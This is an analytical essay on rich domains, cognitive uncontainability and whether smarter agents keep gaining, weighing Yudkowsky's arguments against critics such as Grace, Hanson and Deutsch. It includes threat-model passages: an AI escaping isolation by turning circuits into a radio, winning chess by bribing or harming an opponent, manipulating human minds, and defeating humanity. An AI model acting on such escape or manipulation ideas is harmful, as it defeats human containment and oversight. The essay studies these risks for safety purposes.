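# Rich domains and cognitive uncontainability: do smarter agents keep finding better options?

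## What rich domains and cognitive uncontainability mean

In artificial intelligence, a domain is a kind of problem together with the actions available in it and the rules that decide what those actions do. Tic-tac-toe on paper and chess are both domains, but extra skill helps far more in chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observed that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because people can play that game perfectly too. A superhuman player has no hidden strategy left to find in tic-tac-toe, but has plenty in chess. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Arbital, an online encyclopedia that carried much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI, adds in its entry *Deep Blue* that modern programs play much better with much less computing power. Even these programs make mistakes.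 *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, wrongly rates as wins, although it can easily beat any human.

A task's headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, and chess has some, though nobody knows how much. Several writers think the real world has a great deal, including Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They argue that the world contains strategies people cannot foresee, so people cannot put an upper limit on what a smarter agent would gain. Critics reply that the gains from being smarter shrink quickly, or that something other than intelligence becomes the limiting factor first.

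### Returns to intelligence

The returns to intelligence are how much more of its goals an agent achieves when its cognitive ability rises. The term comes from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, for example, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little for it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed thinking about intelligence in the same way. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) excerpts a passage in which he asks which other factors become limiting when intelligence is very high. A brilliant agent may gain little because it is waiting for a permit or the result of an experiment.

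A more radical hypothesis is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, regardless of the bottlenecks. The newsletter Noahpinion described this position in 2026 and counted the AI researcher François Chollet among its proponents. An Asia Times essay that year also listed AI among the things that face diminishing returns, though it opened with an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years.

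The case for expecting such a decline is that most search spaces are exponentially vast and the easy finds come early, so each further step in performance takes a multiple of the computing power that the previous step took. Yudkowsky (2013) set this out as one of three rival positions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. On this view, performance grows only as the logarithm of the work, log(w), so going from a thousand units of work to a million would double it.

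That paper concerns a narrower question, the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how far an AI gets by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky borrows the number k from nuclear engineering, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below one, self-improvement fizzles out. If k is slightly above one, AI adds gradually to economic growth, and if k is far above one on short timescales, AI improves itself explosively. High returns on reinvestment don't guarantee high returns in the wider sense, or vice versa. An agent that cannot make itself smarter may still outplay everyone in a domain with much room for better play, and being able to improve itself easily doesn't help an agent at tic-tac-toe.

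Much of the disagreement rests on intuition. The post *why do people think intelligence will be easy* calls it baffling that so many people expect returns to hold up just beyond the human level, but acknowledges that the opposite view comes from default intuitions and armchair philosophising. Other proposed limits have a firmer basis in physics and computer science. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially with time, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. A process is computationally irreducible if no one can find its outcome by a method much shorter than running it. How much either would limit a smarter agent depends on the domain.

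### What makes a domain rich

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich if it meets two conditions. First, its space of possible strategies is too large and irregular for humans to find all the best ones by searching. Second, its known mechanics do not let people easily set absolute bounds on what can happen in it or which goals an agent could reach.

Irregularity matters as well as size. In Nim, a game in which players take counters from heaps, the number of positions has no limit, but whenever a winning move exists, players can find it with a short calculation instead of a search.

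Chess on paper is big and irregular, but its rules are closed. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky imagines a universe consisting only of a chessboard and two players, with the rules of chess as its unalterable laws of physics. Even the most talented player in this "logical" chess could not move twice in a row. In an actual room, a player can also bribe or drug the opponent, so Yudkowsky counts real-world chess, but not logical chess, as rich. Yudkowsky's example of an indisputably narrow domain is the much simpler game of logical tic-tac-toe.

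AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer by a team of specialists and volunteers, instead joins the two conditions with "or", so chess counts as rich because of its search space alone. This choice affects what counts as evidence. A superhuman chess program is evidence of how much more search can find within fixed rules, but not about Yudkowsky's second condition, which concerns options outside the rules as people know them.

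Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses a different definition, in which a problem is rich if adding computing power keeps improving on the best solution so far, by large or small amounts. Suppose every strategy is a point in a landscape, and its height is its quality. A perfectly flat valley with a single peak that no feasible search can reach is not rich in this sense, however wide the valley is, and an advanced agent might do no better there than a person. This definition makes it nearly true by definition that more intelligence leads to better solutions in rich domains. Under the two-part definition, which concerns what people can search and what they can rule out, the same statement is an empirical claim that could be false.

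Under the two-part definition, whether a domain is rich also depends on the observer. A small child who cannot yet work through the lines of play in tic-tac-toe cannot search the whole game, and a mind far beyond the human level might search chess as completely as adults can search tic-tac-toe.

Yudkowsky has sketched a spectrum of how rich domains are for human observers. From narrowest to richest, the domains are logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet, and the real world. The spectrum has no scale and isn't based on measurements. Real-world tic-tac-toe has only nine squares, but it ranks as richer than logical Go, which has vastly more positions than chess. Openness to the surroundings evidently matters more in this ordering than the size of the game.

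Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* bases the claim in its title on the fact that real things interact with their surroundings. Every physical system has affordances, which are actions or effects it makes available, whether or not anyone intended them. For example, a computer takes time and draws power as it works, and either can serve as a side channel, a physical trace of a computation that reveals information its designers did not mean to release. However, interaction alone does not create a usable option. A pebble thrown on Earth exerts a tiny pull on the Moon, but according to the same page, an AI could apparently do nothing with that pull.

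### Agents that people cannot hold in mind

Richness is a property of domains, while cognitive uncontainability is a property of agents. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when observers cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. A program on a disconnected computer in a locked room may still be uncontainable, because the term refers to what observers can imagine and not to physical confinement.

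Yudkowsky gives the example of a novice playing a powerful chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but easily contains it in the larger world, knowing that it will not suddenly reach out and upset the board. The same program is therefore containable in one domain but not in another. Logical chess is not rich in Yudkowsky's strict sense, so the example also shows that an agent can be uncontainable in a domain with closed and fully known rules, as long as there are too many lines of play to search. Tic-tac-toe on paper has few enough lines to search, and *strong uncontainability* notes that every agent is containable there, provided there is no real opponent to manipulate.

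In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, the agent uses facts that observers don't know, so they would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Similarly, an 11th-century reader could not have seen the point of a sketch of an air conditioner. According to Arbital, strong uncontainability is more likely in rich domains, because they are more likely to have undiscovered rules, and it may leave people unable to put a low upper bound on the agent's success.

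An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than its observers. It may be less capable overall but search a part of the space of options that people handle badly. Yudkowsky suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. A surprising strategy is therefore poor evidence that the agent is smarter than people, and better evidence that the domain held an option nobody had considered.

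### Predicting the win without the moves

Superior intelligence is still the classic source of uncontainability. Yudkowsky calls our inability to predict a smarter agent's exact actions Vingean unpredictability, after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it using the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves, so a weaker player cannot predict all its moves.

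An observer can be confident about the result without being able to predict the moves that lead to it. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) compares this to a ride to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't guess which way the driver will turn at each junction, but knows where the car will end up because the driver is competent and wants to get there. Some readers of the post were unimpressed. One objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable hole, yet nobody considers gravity intelligent.

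Suppose an onlooker assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, perhaps 5% each if there are 20 legal moves and the onlooker has no idea which is best. An imaginary player that Arbital calls RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The onlooker has the same expectations about both players' moves on every turn, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

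A surprising move also has opposite implications for the two programs. Deep Blue plays a move only when it estimates a higher expected value for that move than for any other legal move. If the move looks poor to an onlooker, the onlooker most likely missed something, and the game will probably go better for Deep Blue than the onlooker had thought. A RandomBlue move that looks poor probably is poor. Another reader of the 2008 post pointed out that the pinball resembles RandomBlue, since the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish. To predict how Deep Blue's game will end, the onlooker also has to know that the program chooses its moves to win.

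Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts this reasoning to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to prediction without the aid of a machine. A reader objected there that anyone could in principle find Deep Blue's every move by working through its computations with pencil and paper. The objection is correct, so the unpredictability depends on time and tools and does not require an absolute barrier between a weaker mind and a stronger one. Similarly, according to AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, a player who had memorised the entire tree of possible games could be certain of not losing even to Stockfish. Memorising that much is feasible for tic-tac-toe but nowhere near feasible for chess.

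### From Vinge to the 2025 book

Vinge first met the problem when he tried to follow his story "Bookworm, Run!" with one about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell sent it back with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended the problem to forecasting. He argued that existing models of the future would fail when superhuman intelligence arrived, and that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully were already running into "an opaque wall across the future".

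Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can write out a smarter agent's moves, but thought it was still possible to know something about such an agent. The October 2008 post with the airport ride is part of the attempt to work out what can be known. Yudkowsky's earlier story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines an Earth with an average IQ of 140 whose astronomers see the stars begin to change. According to the summary in its later rerun, even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently in absolute terms, and a large team studying an interstellar transmission bit by bit could deduce something like Galileo's law of gravity from one or two frames of a picture. Yudkowsky later cited the story as the paradigm of a rich domain. It is an illustration and not evidence, since the author decides what the team deduces.

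The Arbital pages of 2015 turned these intuitions into defined terms. Ten years later the idea reached a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which Kraus (2025) reviewed for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Its sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", discusses how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, and the book's *Resources for Chapter 6* takes up the objection that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* makes a similar case by comparing a superintelligence to the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, whose winning moves an ordinary opponent cannot predict. It adds that the comparison holds only if the space of strategies is large and complex, with room for surprisingly effective ones. Without that condition, the same reasoning would wrongly imply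 that a superintelligence could beat anyone at paper tic-tac-toe.

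## The argument from unforeseen options to high returns

Yudkowsky argued in several places that a smarter agent would gain a great deal in the real world, but never set the argument out in full. Assembled from those texts, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Almost every real problem is entangled with the rest of the world.
2. This entanglement gives agents options that nobody has listed.
3. A smarter agent finds more of these options.
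4. Some of them are far better than the best options people know, and the agent can carry them out.
5. Such options do not run out soon above the human level.
6. Therefore, the returns to intelligence stay high.

Arbital explicitly states that real problems are entangled with the rest of the world and gives examples of the options this creates. In 2013 Yudkowsky came close to stating premise 3, writing that a rational agent will deliberately look for useful physical possibilities that people don't know about. Premises 4 and 5 are implicit, but the conclusion needs both. If every unlisted option were slightly worse than the best known one, an agent could find a million of them and gain nothing. And if there were only one excellent option just beyond human reach, the first superhuman agent would take it and even smarter ones would do no better.

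### Ways to win a real game of chess

Arbital illustrates entanglement with a list of ways a player could win a chess game in an actual room. The mildest is to choose a move especially likely to fool this particular opponent. The move is legal, but the rules of chess don't determine which positions a given person tends to misread. The player could also annoy the opponent, try to cause a memory error, offer a bribe of candy or easy wins in future games, or drug or shoot the opponent.

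Other entries on the list target the result instead. The player could switch pieces while the opponent looks away, pay the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. In the most elaborate entry, the player forces badly designed circuits to work as a radio, reaches a nearby wireless network and builds a smarter agent on the Internet. That agent invents molecular nanotechnology and rearranges the universe so that the player appears to have won. Finally, the player might get what winning was supposed to achieve in an entirely different way. Someone who only wanted the prize money, for example, might find an easier way to earn it.

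The list shows that the rules of chess leave out much of what can decide a game, but it supports the rest of the argument less well. A person wrote it, so its entries are options that people have already thought of, and most of them, such as bribing a referee, take little intelligence. Several are also worse than playing well, since they could lead to a ban or prison. An agent's options also depend on its access to the world, so a program that can only display its moves on a screen cannot hand out candy. The radio entry describes how such a program might get around this limit, but gives no reason to think it would succeed. Still, if one person could come up with a dozen options, there are probably more.

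### The one-in-three claim

The phrase "almost all" real-world domains is vague, so Arbital replaced it with a probability. Under the revised claim, people should assign a probability of at least 1/3 to a superintelligence being cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability Oracle". Such an Oracle is a hypothetical AI that only tells people whether a statement has a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics.

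Arbital doesn't derive the figure of 1/3. It is a fairly modest minimum, so someone could accept it and still think a particular superintelligence is more likely than not to be containable. The claim also concerns only whether people can hold the agent's strategies in mind, so it would be true even if those strategies gained the agent very little.

The claim is more useful as a warning to people designing safe AI. One approach to building oracles, AIs that only answer questions, is to restrict their options so drastically that the domain becomes narrow even from the AI's perspective. The designers also have to know they have succeeded. The entry *rich domain* recommends being conservative about which domains to call narrow, assuming that a smarter intelligence could exploit the tiniest loophole in the designers' reasoning. It also recommends flagging every point where a safety argument relies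 on the agent having few strategies.

### Lacking a ceiling and having a high value

Being unable to set a ceiling on what an agent could gain does not show that it would gain a lot. Suppose engineers keep an AI on an isolated computer and think there is a 2% chance that it has some way out that nobody has imagined. If an escape would be catastrophic, that chance is reason enough not to rely on the isolation. An investor deciding whether to pay for a smarter AI needs to know how much more it would earn. The investor can infer little about that from a 2% chance of an unforeseen option without some estimate of what the option is worth.

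A ceiling can also exist without anyone knowing where it is. Chess has one, and nobody knows how far the best programs fall short of it, but that isn't evidence that the gap is large.

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky concluded that trying to bound the abilities of a smarter agent is "unreliable in a fundamental sense", but that this does not make it certain that a being marginally smarter than humans would take over the universe in five seconds. Yudkowsky wrote that it was unclear what probability to give to lesser feats. Yudkowsky put the discussion of unknown options last among the paper's arguments for an intelligence explosion because the others were meant to work without it, and chose policy proposals that would not be very sensitive to the answer. A plan that is safe only if the agent lacks unforeseen options depends much more on the answer.

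### The record of past advantages

History might supply the missing estimate of value. Yudkowsky points out that people in the 21st century can do things that would be magic by the standards of the 11th, and that chimpanzees cannot comprehend humans even though the two species' brains are not very different. Yudkowsky infers from this a significant probability that faster or better minds could do almost anything, but calls the analogy "important albeit dangerous". *Strong uncontainability* similarly asks why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe.

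The comparison between centuries is good evidence that there were far better options than anyone at the time had listed. It is much weaker evidence that a smarter agent would have found them, because people in the 20th century had much the same brains as people in the 10th, plus a thousand more years of discoveries. The comparison with chimpanzees involves different brains, but it is a single case, and humans also owe much of their success to passing on what they learn.

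*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the Spanish conquistadors as an example of how a relatively small advantage in science, technology and planning can lead to dominance. The Spanish were also helped by local allies and smallpox, so it is hard to say how much of their victory came from better thinking. The role of intelligence is clearer in the settlement of new habitats. According to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper that questions the value of general intelligence, humans used their intelligence to colonise deserts, tundra and oceanic islands very unlike the savannah where they evolved.

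Discoveries can also remove options. People in the 19th century didn't know that the speed of light is a limit. According to *strong uncontainability*, chemistry is now so well understood that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The same entry treats the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens, as weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, because the absence of aliens would be even harder to explain if such travel were possible.

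Past gains don't show how far away the next ceiling is, either. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a standard equation for growth that levels off, Ȧ = kA − kA²/K. Here A is the AI's capability, Ȧ is the rate at which it grows, k is a constant and K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, the second term cancels only 1% of the growth, so the curve looks almost exactly like unlimited exponential growth. At A = K, growth stops. An observer near the start of the curve could not easily tell a nearby ceiling from a distant one. Ord adds that a plateau might come many orders of magnitude above the starting point, so a ceiling does not imply low returns.

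### Expected success and the statistics of search

An onlooker can expect Deep Blue to win without foreseeing its moves, because there is evidence that it is good at chess. This suggests another way to connect unforeseen moves with high value, but the onlooker's confidence doesn't carry over to domains where nobody has seen the agent perform, or to tasks that leave little room for skill.

The argument also risks circularity. If "smarter" means "better at achieving goals in the real world", then smarter agents achieve more by definition. If it means having more computing power or higher scores on reasoning tests, we need evidence that those things lead to more success. Smarter agents also don't necessarily find more options. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the ability to predict from the ability to propose actions. An agent that predicts accurately can still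 think of fewer things to try than one that predicts badly.

Yudkowsky offers a more general reason to expect gains. Unknown options may be very good or very bad, but a rational agent chooses among the options it finds and ignores the bad ones. Suppose the best known option is worth 100, and a new option is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50. An agent that takes the new option blindly gets 100 on average. An agent that can tell what the new option is worth takes it only if it is worth 150, and gets 125 on average. With two independent options of this kind, the average rises to 137.5.

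If the unlisted options were worth either 101 or 99, however, finding two of them would raise the average only to 100.75. Unknown options should raise expected gains because the agent can select the best one, but the size of the gain depends on how widely the options vary and on whether the agent can judge an option before committing to it. An agent that often mistakes the 50s for 150s loses much of the benefit.

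### Whether the agent itself would expect to gain

An agent deciding whether to become smarter cannot foresee its successor's moves in a domain that is rich even for the agent, just as human observers cannot foresee the agent's own moves. The agent therefore cannot justify the upgrade by pointing to the particular options its successor will find.

In tic-tac-toe, a perfect player can prove that it would gain nothing by getting smarter. In a rich domain, an agent has no such proof, but that alone isn't a reason to spend resources on an upgrade. It would need positive evidence that the upgrade would help, and it might have more of this evidence than people do. For example, it could check how much earlier upgrades helped, or test a successor on small problems whose answers it can verify.

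The agent would also have to compare the upgrade with other uses of its resources. Yudkowsky describes a rational agent as one that invests where it expects the highest returns. If the agent is mostly waiting for experiments to finish, it may do better to buy more laboratory equipment. It might also be unable to improve itself. Yudkowsky allows that AIs below some threshold may be like mice, which would struggle to do better than chance at modifying mice. Similarly, repeatedly running an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs more efficient, on itself does not cause an intelligence explosion.

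### Headroom and shared knowledge

Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), treated the amount of headroom above human performance as an open question and guessed "a lot, but it isn't obvious". People can already solve a Rubik's cube about as reliably as a machine, and forks are perhaps 95% as good as they can be. A task can also have little headroom because it is too hard. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes such a task as having a "low ceiling" that even a superintelligence cannot get past. Grace expects more headroom where thinking speed is the bottleneck or where people use clumsy methods. Calculators could beat people at arithmetic by a wide margin because people can hold only a few digits in their heads.

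A defender of high returns can reply that only some of the routes to an agent's goal need to have room for improvement. An agent that cannot make a fork twice as good can sell something else if its goal is profit. This reply works best for open-ended goals and doesn't help a customer who only wants a better fork.

When agents compete, the returns to being smarter than one's rivals can be high even if a general rise in intelligence would gain nobody anything. A slightly better lawyer, for example, can win many more cases. But Grace also imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence attorneys, with everything staying as it was.

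Grace's other main objection is that people are powerful because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. Grace also cites a rough estimate that, in modern society, people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 more per year than people of average IQ. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* counts cognitive ability among the strongest predictors of income, but even a strong predictor can correspond to a modest difference in earnings.

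Grace partly answers the objection that no individual can outdo a civilisation by suggesting that AIs could probably learn most of what people know by reading the Internet, and might be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. If Anyone Builds It adds that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people and can copy themselves, so one AI project might do as much thinking as a whole society. This is a good answer, but it relies on the quantity of thinking, and would hold even if people could easily foresee all the resulting options.

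### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a few brilliant ideas could give one AI a decisive lead. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes him comparing that idea to "a super-villain comic book plot". In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), Hanson argues that brains, economies and large software systems usually improve through many small changes. The brain seems to use many different modules for a single task, and the more modules there are, the less improving any one of them helps overall. Google's software gave it a large advantage in its industry, but a small one relative to the world economy. Rivals can also copy an innovation or trade with the innovator.

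Hanson disputes the idea that one small team and its AI could overtake the rest of the world within days or months. That idea could be wrong even if the world is full of undiscovered options. His view is more about how those options are found. If each is a small improvement and millions of other people and machines are also searching, a slightly smarter agent gains only a slightly larger share.

Open Philanthropy replied that a few insights might let an AI learn very quickly how to improve at many things. The finished system could be as complicated as Hanson expects, but its complexity would have come from simple learning algorithms. Hanson separately suggested that a very powerful AI would have enormous internal coordination problems. A commenter on *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* responded that training can adjust every part of a neural network to serve one objective, which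 no company can do to its employees.

Hanson also argues that large parts of the world grew together in earlier economic revolutions. Another commenter in the same discussion disagreed, estimating that the human revolution began with a few thousand people in East Africa, the farming revolution with up to a million in Mesopotamia, and the industrial revolution with a few million in Britain. These examples support the claim that a small group can start a change that transforms the world, but not the claim that it could take over within weeks, since farming took thousands of years to spread.

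*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to extrapolating from such trends at all. It argues that to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction, people should work out the effects of the energy released. This advice is reasonable when the mechanism is known. But nobody can calculate the value of an option nobody has thought of, so on this question the advice leaves both sides without enough evidence.

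### The cost of trying things out

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning ability has diminishing returns in real-world domains, and contrasts them with closed domains such as mathematics. This nearly reverses Yudkowsky's view that open domains are the rich ones. The two positions are partly compatible, because an open domain can contain more good options even if each is harder to evaluate by thought alone. An agent may then have to test options physically, and greater intelligence cannot always speed up those tests.

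*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models this limit with an agent that chooses which hypothesis to test next. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of choosing a productive one is β + (1 − β)r. When one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the smarter agent is about 4.8 times as fast. This ratio grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but it can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or nine.

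In Luuk's simulations, the better of these two agents had an advantage of 1.8 to 8.9 times. Test speed mattered more. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish in a simulated physical domain, but only 9.4 in a digital one where each test was 100 times faster. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital domains.

The simulations support the narrower point that choosing better experiments does not make each one quicker. The ninefold cap follows from defining intelligence as the probability of choosing well from a given pool. The main measure is how soon an agent achieves all the gains available to it, not how valuable those gains are. Agents can unlock new hypotheses as they learn, but only ones that Luuk built into the simulated landscape, so a smarter agent cannot think of one he left out.

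## Whether people can recognise a good strategy once shown it

A strategy nobody has thought of may look obviously good as soon as someone points it out. For example, a person who can't find the factors of 8,051 can check in a minute that 83 times 97 gives that number. Other strategies look useless until people learn some new fact about the world. There may also be strategies that no human could follow, however patiently someone explained them. Strong uncontainability covers the last two kinds.

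### The air conditioner

A person in the 10th century who was asked how people in the 20th might cool their houses would understand the problem, and might suggest building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the house. They would not think of an air conditioner, or see from its blueprint that it would cool a house. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and sheds that heat outdoors. When the pressure drops again, the fluid turns cold and absorbs heat from the room. The 10th-century person doesn't know that pressure affects temperature, so they would have no reason to expect cold air from this device, and they have never heard of electricity, so they couldn't see what would drive the compressor. Even if they imagined the exact design by chance, they would have no reason to build it.

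Yudkowsky specifies that nobody runs the air conditioner or explains how it works. Without those conditions, the difficulty mostly disappears. A few minutes beside a working air conditioner would convince anyone that it cools a room, and schoolchildren can understand the explanation. A chimpanzee could feel the cold air too, but no lesson would teach it the principle. Much of the disagreement is about whether people facing a superintelligence would be more like the medieval reader or the chimpanzee.

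Demonstrations aren't always possible. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky (2022) considers plans that would change the whole world, which people can't safely try out. He argues that people can't check such a plan on paper either, because its effects pass through a world they only partly understand. He also argues that an AI whose actions people fully understand beforehand must be much weaker than people in that domain. His argument is plausible for plans whose effects spread through a whole society, but it isn't true of every problem, since some answers, like the factors of 8,051, are far easier to check than to find.

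### Unknown domains and known laws

One argument for strong uncontainability is that people understand some important domains poorly, including their own minds. *AGI Ruin* mentions optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and the afterimages that strong stimuli leave. An agent that understood the mechanisms might influence people using methods that look pointless when described. These examples are good evidence that minds react in unexpected ways, but weaker evidence that an agent could use those reactions, since nobody has found a way to persuade people with afterimages, for example.

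Another argument is that people in past centuries didn't know all the laws of nature, so people today probably don't either. However, people made all the past discoveries, so every example from history is one that people came to understand. The argument supports the claim that more strategies like the air conditioner exist, but provides very little evidence about strategies that no human could follow.

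On the other hand, people have tested some laws so thoroughly that they can rule things out. Chemistry can't turn lead into gold, for example, because the number of protons in the nucleus determines whether an atom is lead or gold, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the nucleus. This rules out only chemical methods. Physicists have made minute amounts of gold from lead in particle accelerators by knocking protons out of the nuclei.

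People can also know the laws and miss what follows from them. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that yielded 15 megatons, 9 more than expected. The lithium-7 in its fuel turned into tritium, a form of hydrogen that feeds fusion, far faster than the designers had expected. They had believed that only the fuel's other lithium isotope, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion. Once they knew about the lithium-7 reaction, they understood it easily.

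The Fermi paradox gives a weaker reason to rule out faster-than-light travel, since intelligent life might just be too rare for people to have seen any aliens. The argument also applies only to abilities whose effects people would notice across interstellar distances, so it can't rule out a new way to persuade voters.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that people can eventually understand anything that can be explained. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reasons that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can, limited only by speed and memory, both of which technology can equalise.

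The forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes a fuller version from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if people merely lack speed or memory, they can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If Rees means that they lack something no automation could supply, Deutsch thinks he is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch considers equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural.

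Deutsch doesn't think people can foresee every strategy. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Walker, he said that nobody in 1900 would have expected uranium to be the key to unlimited electricity by 2000, although physicists had just discovered radioactivity. His 2019 essay adds that, without running an AGI, nobody can prove from its initial state what it will never think. He therefore accepts something close to ordinary cognitive uncontainability, and rejects only the idea that some strategies would remain incomprehensible however they were explained.

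In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen criticises inferring, in general, what a mind could understand from what it could compute. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant will exist. Even if it did, the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant, and it is unclear what would have equipped the ant to use them well.

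Computers can already carry out far more steps than people can. A person who completed one elementary step per second for 80 years, without sleeping, would get through about 2.5 billion. A computer that performs a trillion steps per second does as many in 2.5 milliseconds. If the shortest version of an explanation takes that many steps, a person can't work through it unaided.

Deutsch would let the person use a computer, but then it is less clear that the person understands the result. One reader of the forum post argued that Einstein's pencil helped him because the important points ended up in his brain, where he could reason further with them. Another could imagine using an infinite notebook and unlimited time to compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, but thought this had little to do with understanding it. A defender of Deutsch answered that he does not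 equate explaining with computing. This is a fair reading of the passages, but it weakens the case for Deutsch's conclusion, because if understanding takes more than computation, the fact that brains are universal computers does not establish that people can understand everything.

Deutsch could still be right about people whose minds technology has greatly extended. The reader who discussed Einstein's pencil accepted that a gradually augmented brain might come to understand anything. But the augmented person might not be able to explain it to their unaugmented self, just as the reader could not explain to a kindergartner what group theory implies for semiconductors. Someone who has to approve an AI's plan this week cannot wait decades for the upgrades they would need to understand it.

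### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Mathematicians have worked through AI-generated proofs and understood them, but engineers have failed to explain some circuits that automated search produced. Someone may still explain these circuits, so they don't settle whether people can recognise a good strategy once shown it.

A chess experiment directly tested whether people can learn from a superhuman player. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

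The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to choosing a move. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered. They looked for a vector v such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity t moves into the preferred and worse lines. This means the preferred line always contains at least as much of the concept as the worse one. For lines that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that met the condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave out irrelevant features.

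The next two steps left fewer than 2 in 100 of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues first trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions. This teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently reconstruct them better than patterns from human games did.

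In a puzzle for one of the surviving concepts, a grandmaster made a natural move, developing a bishop towards the centre. AlphaZero used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. White stood better afterwards because the pawn move had left Black's king vulnerable, and without it the sacrifice would have lost. The concept's other puzzle involved a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, which the grandmaster described as "not natural".

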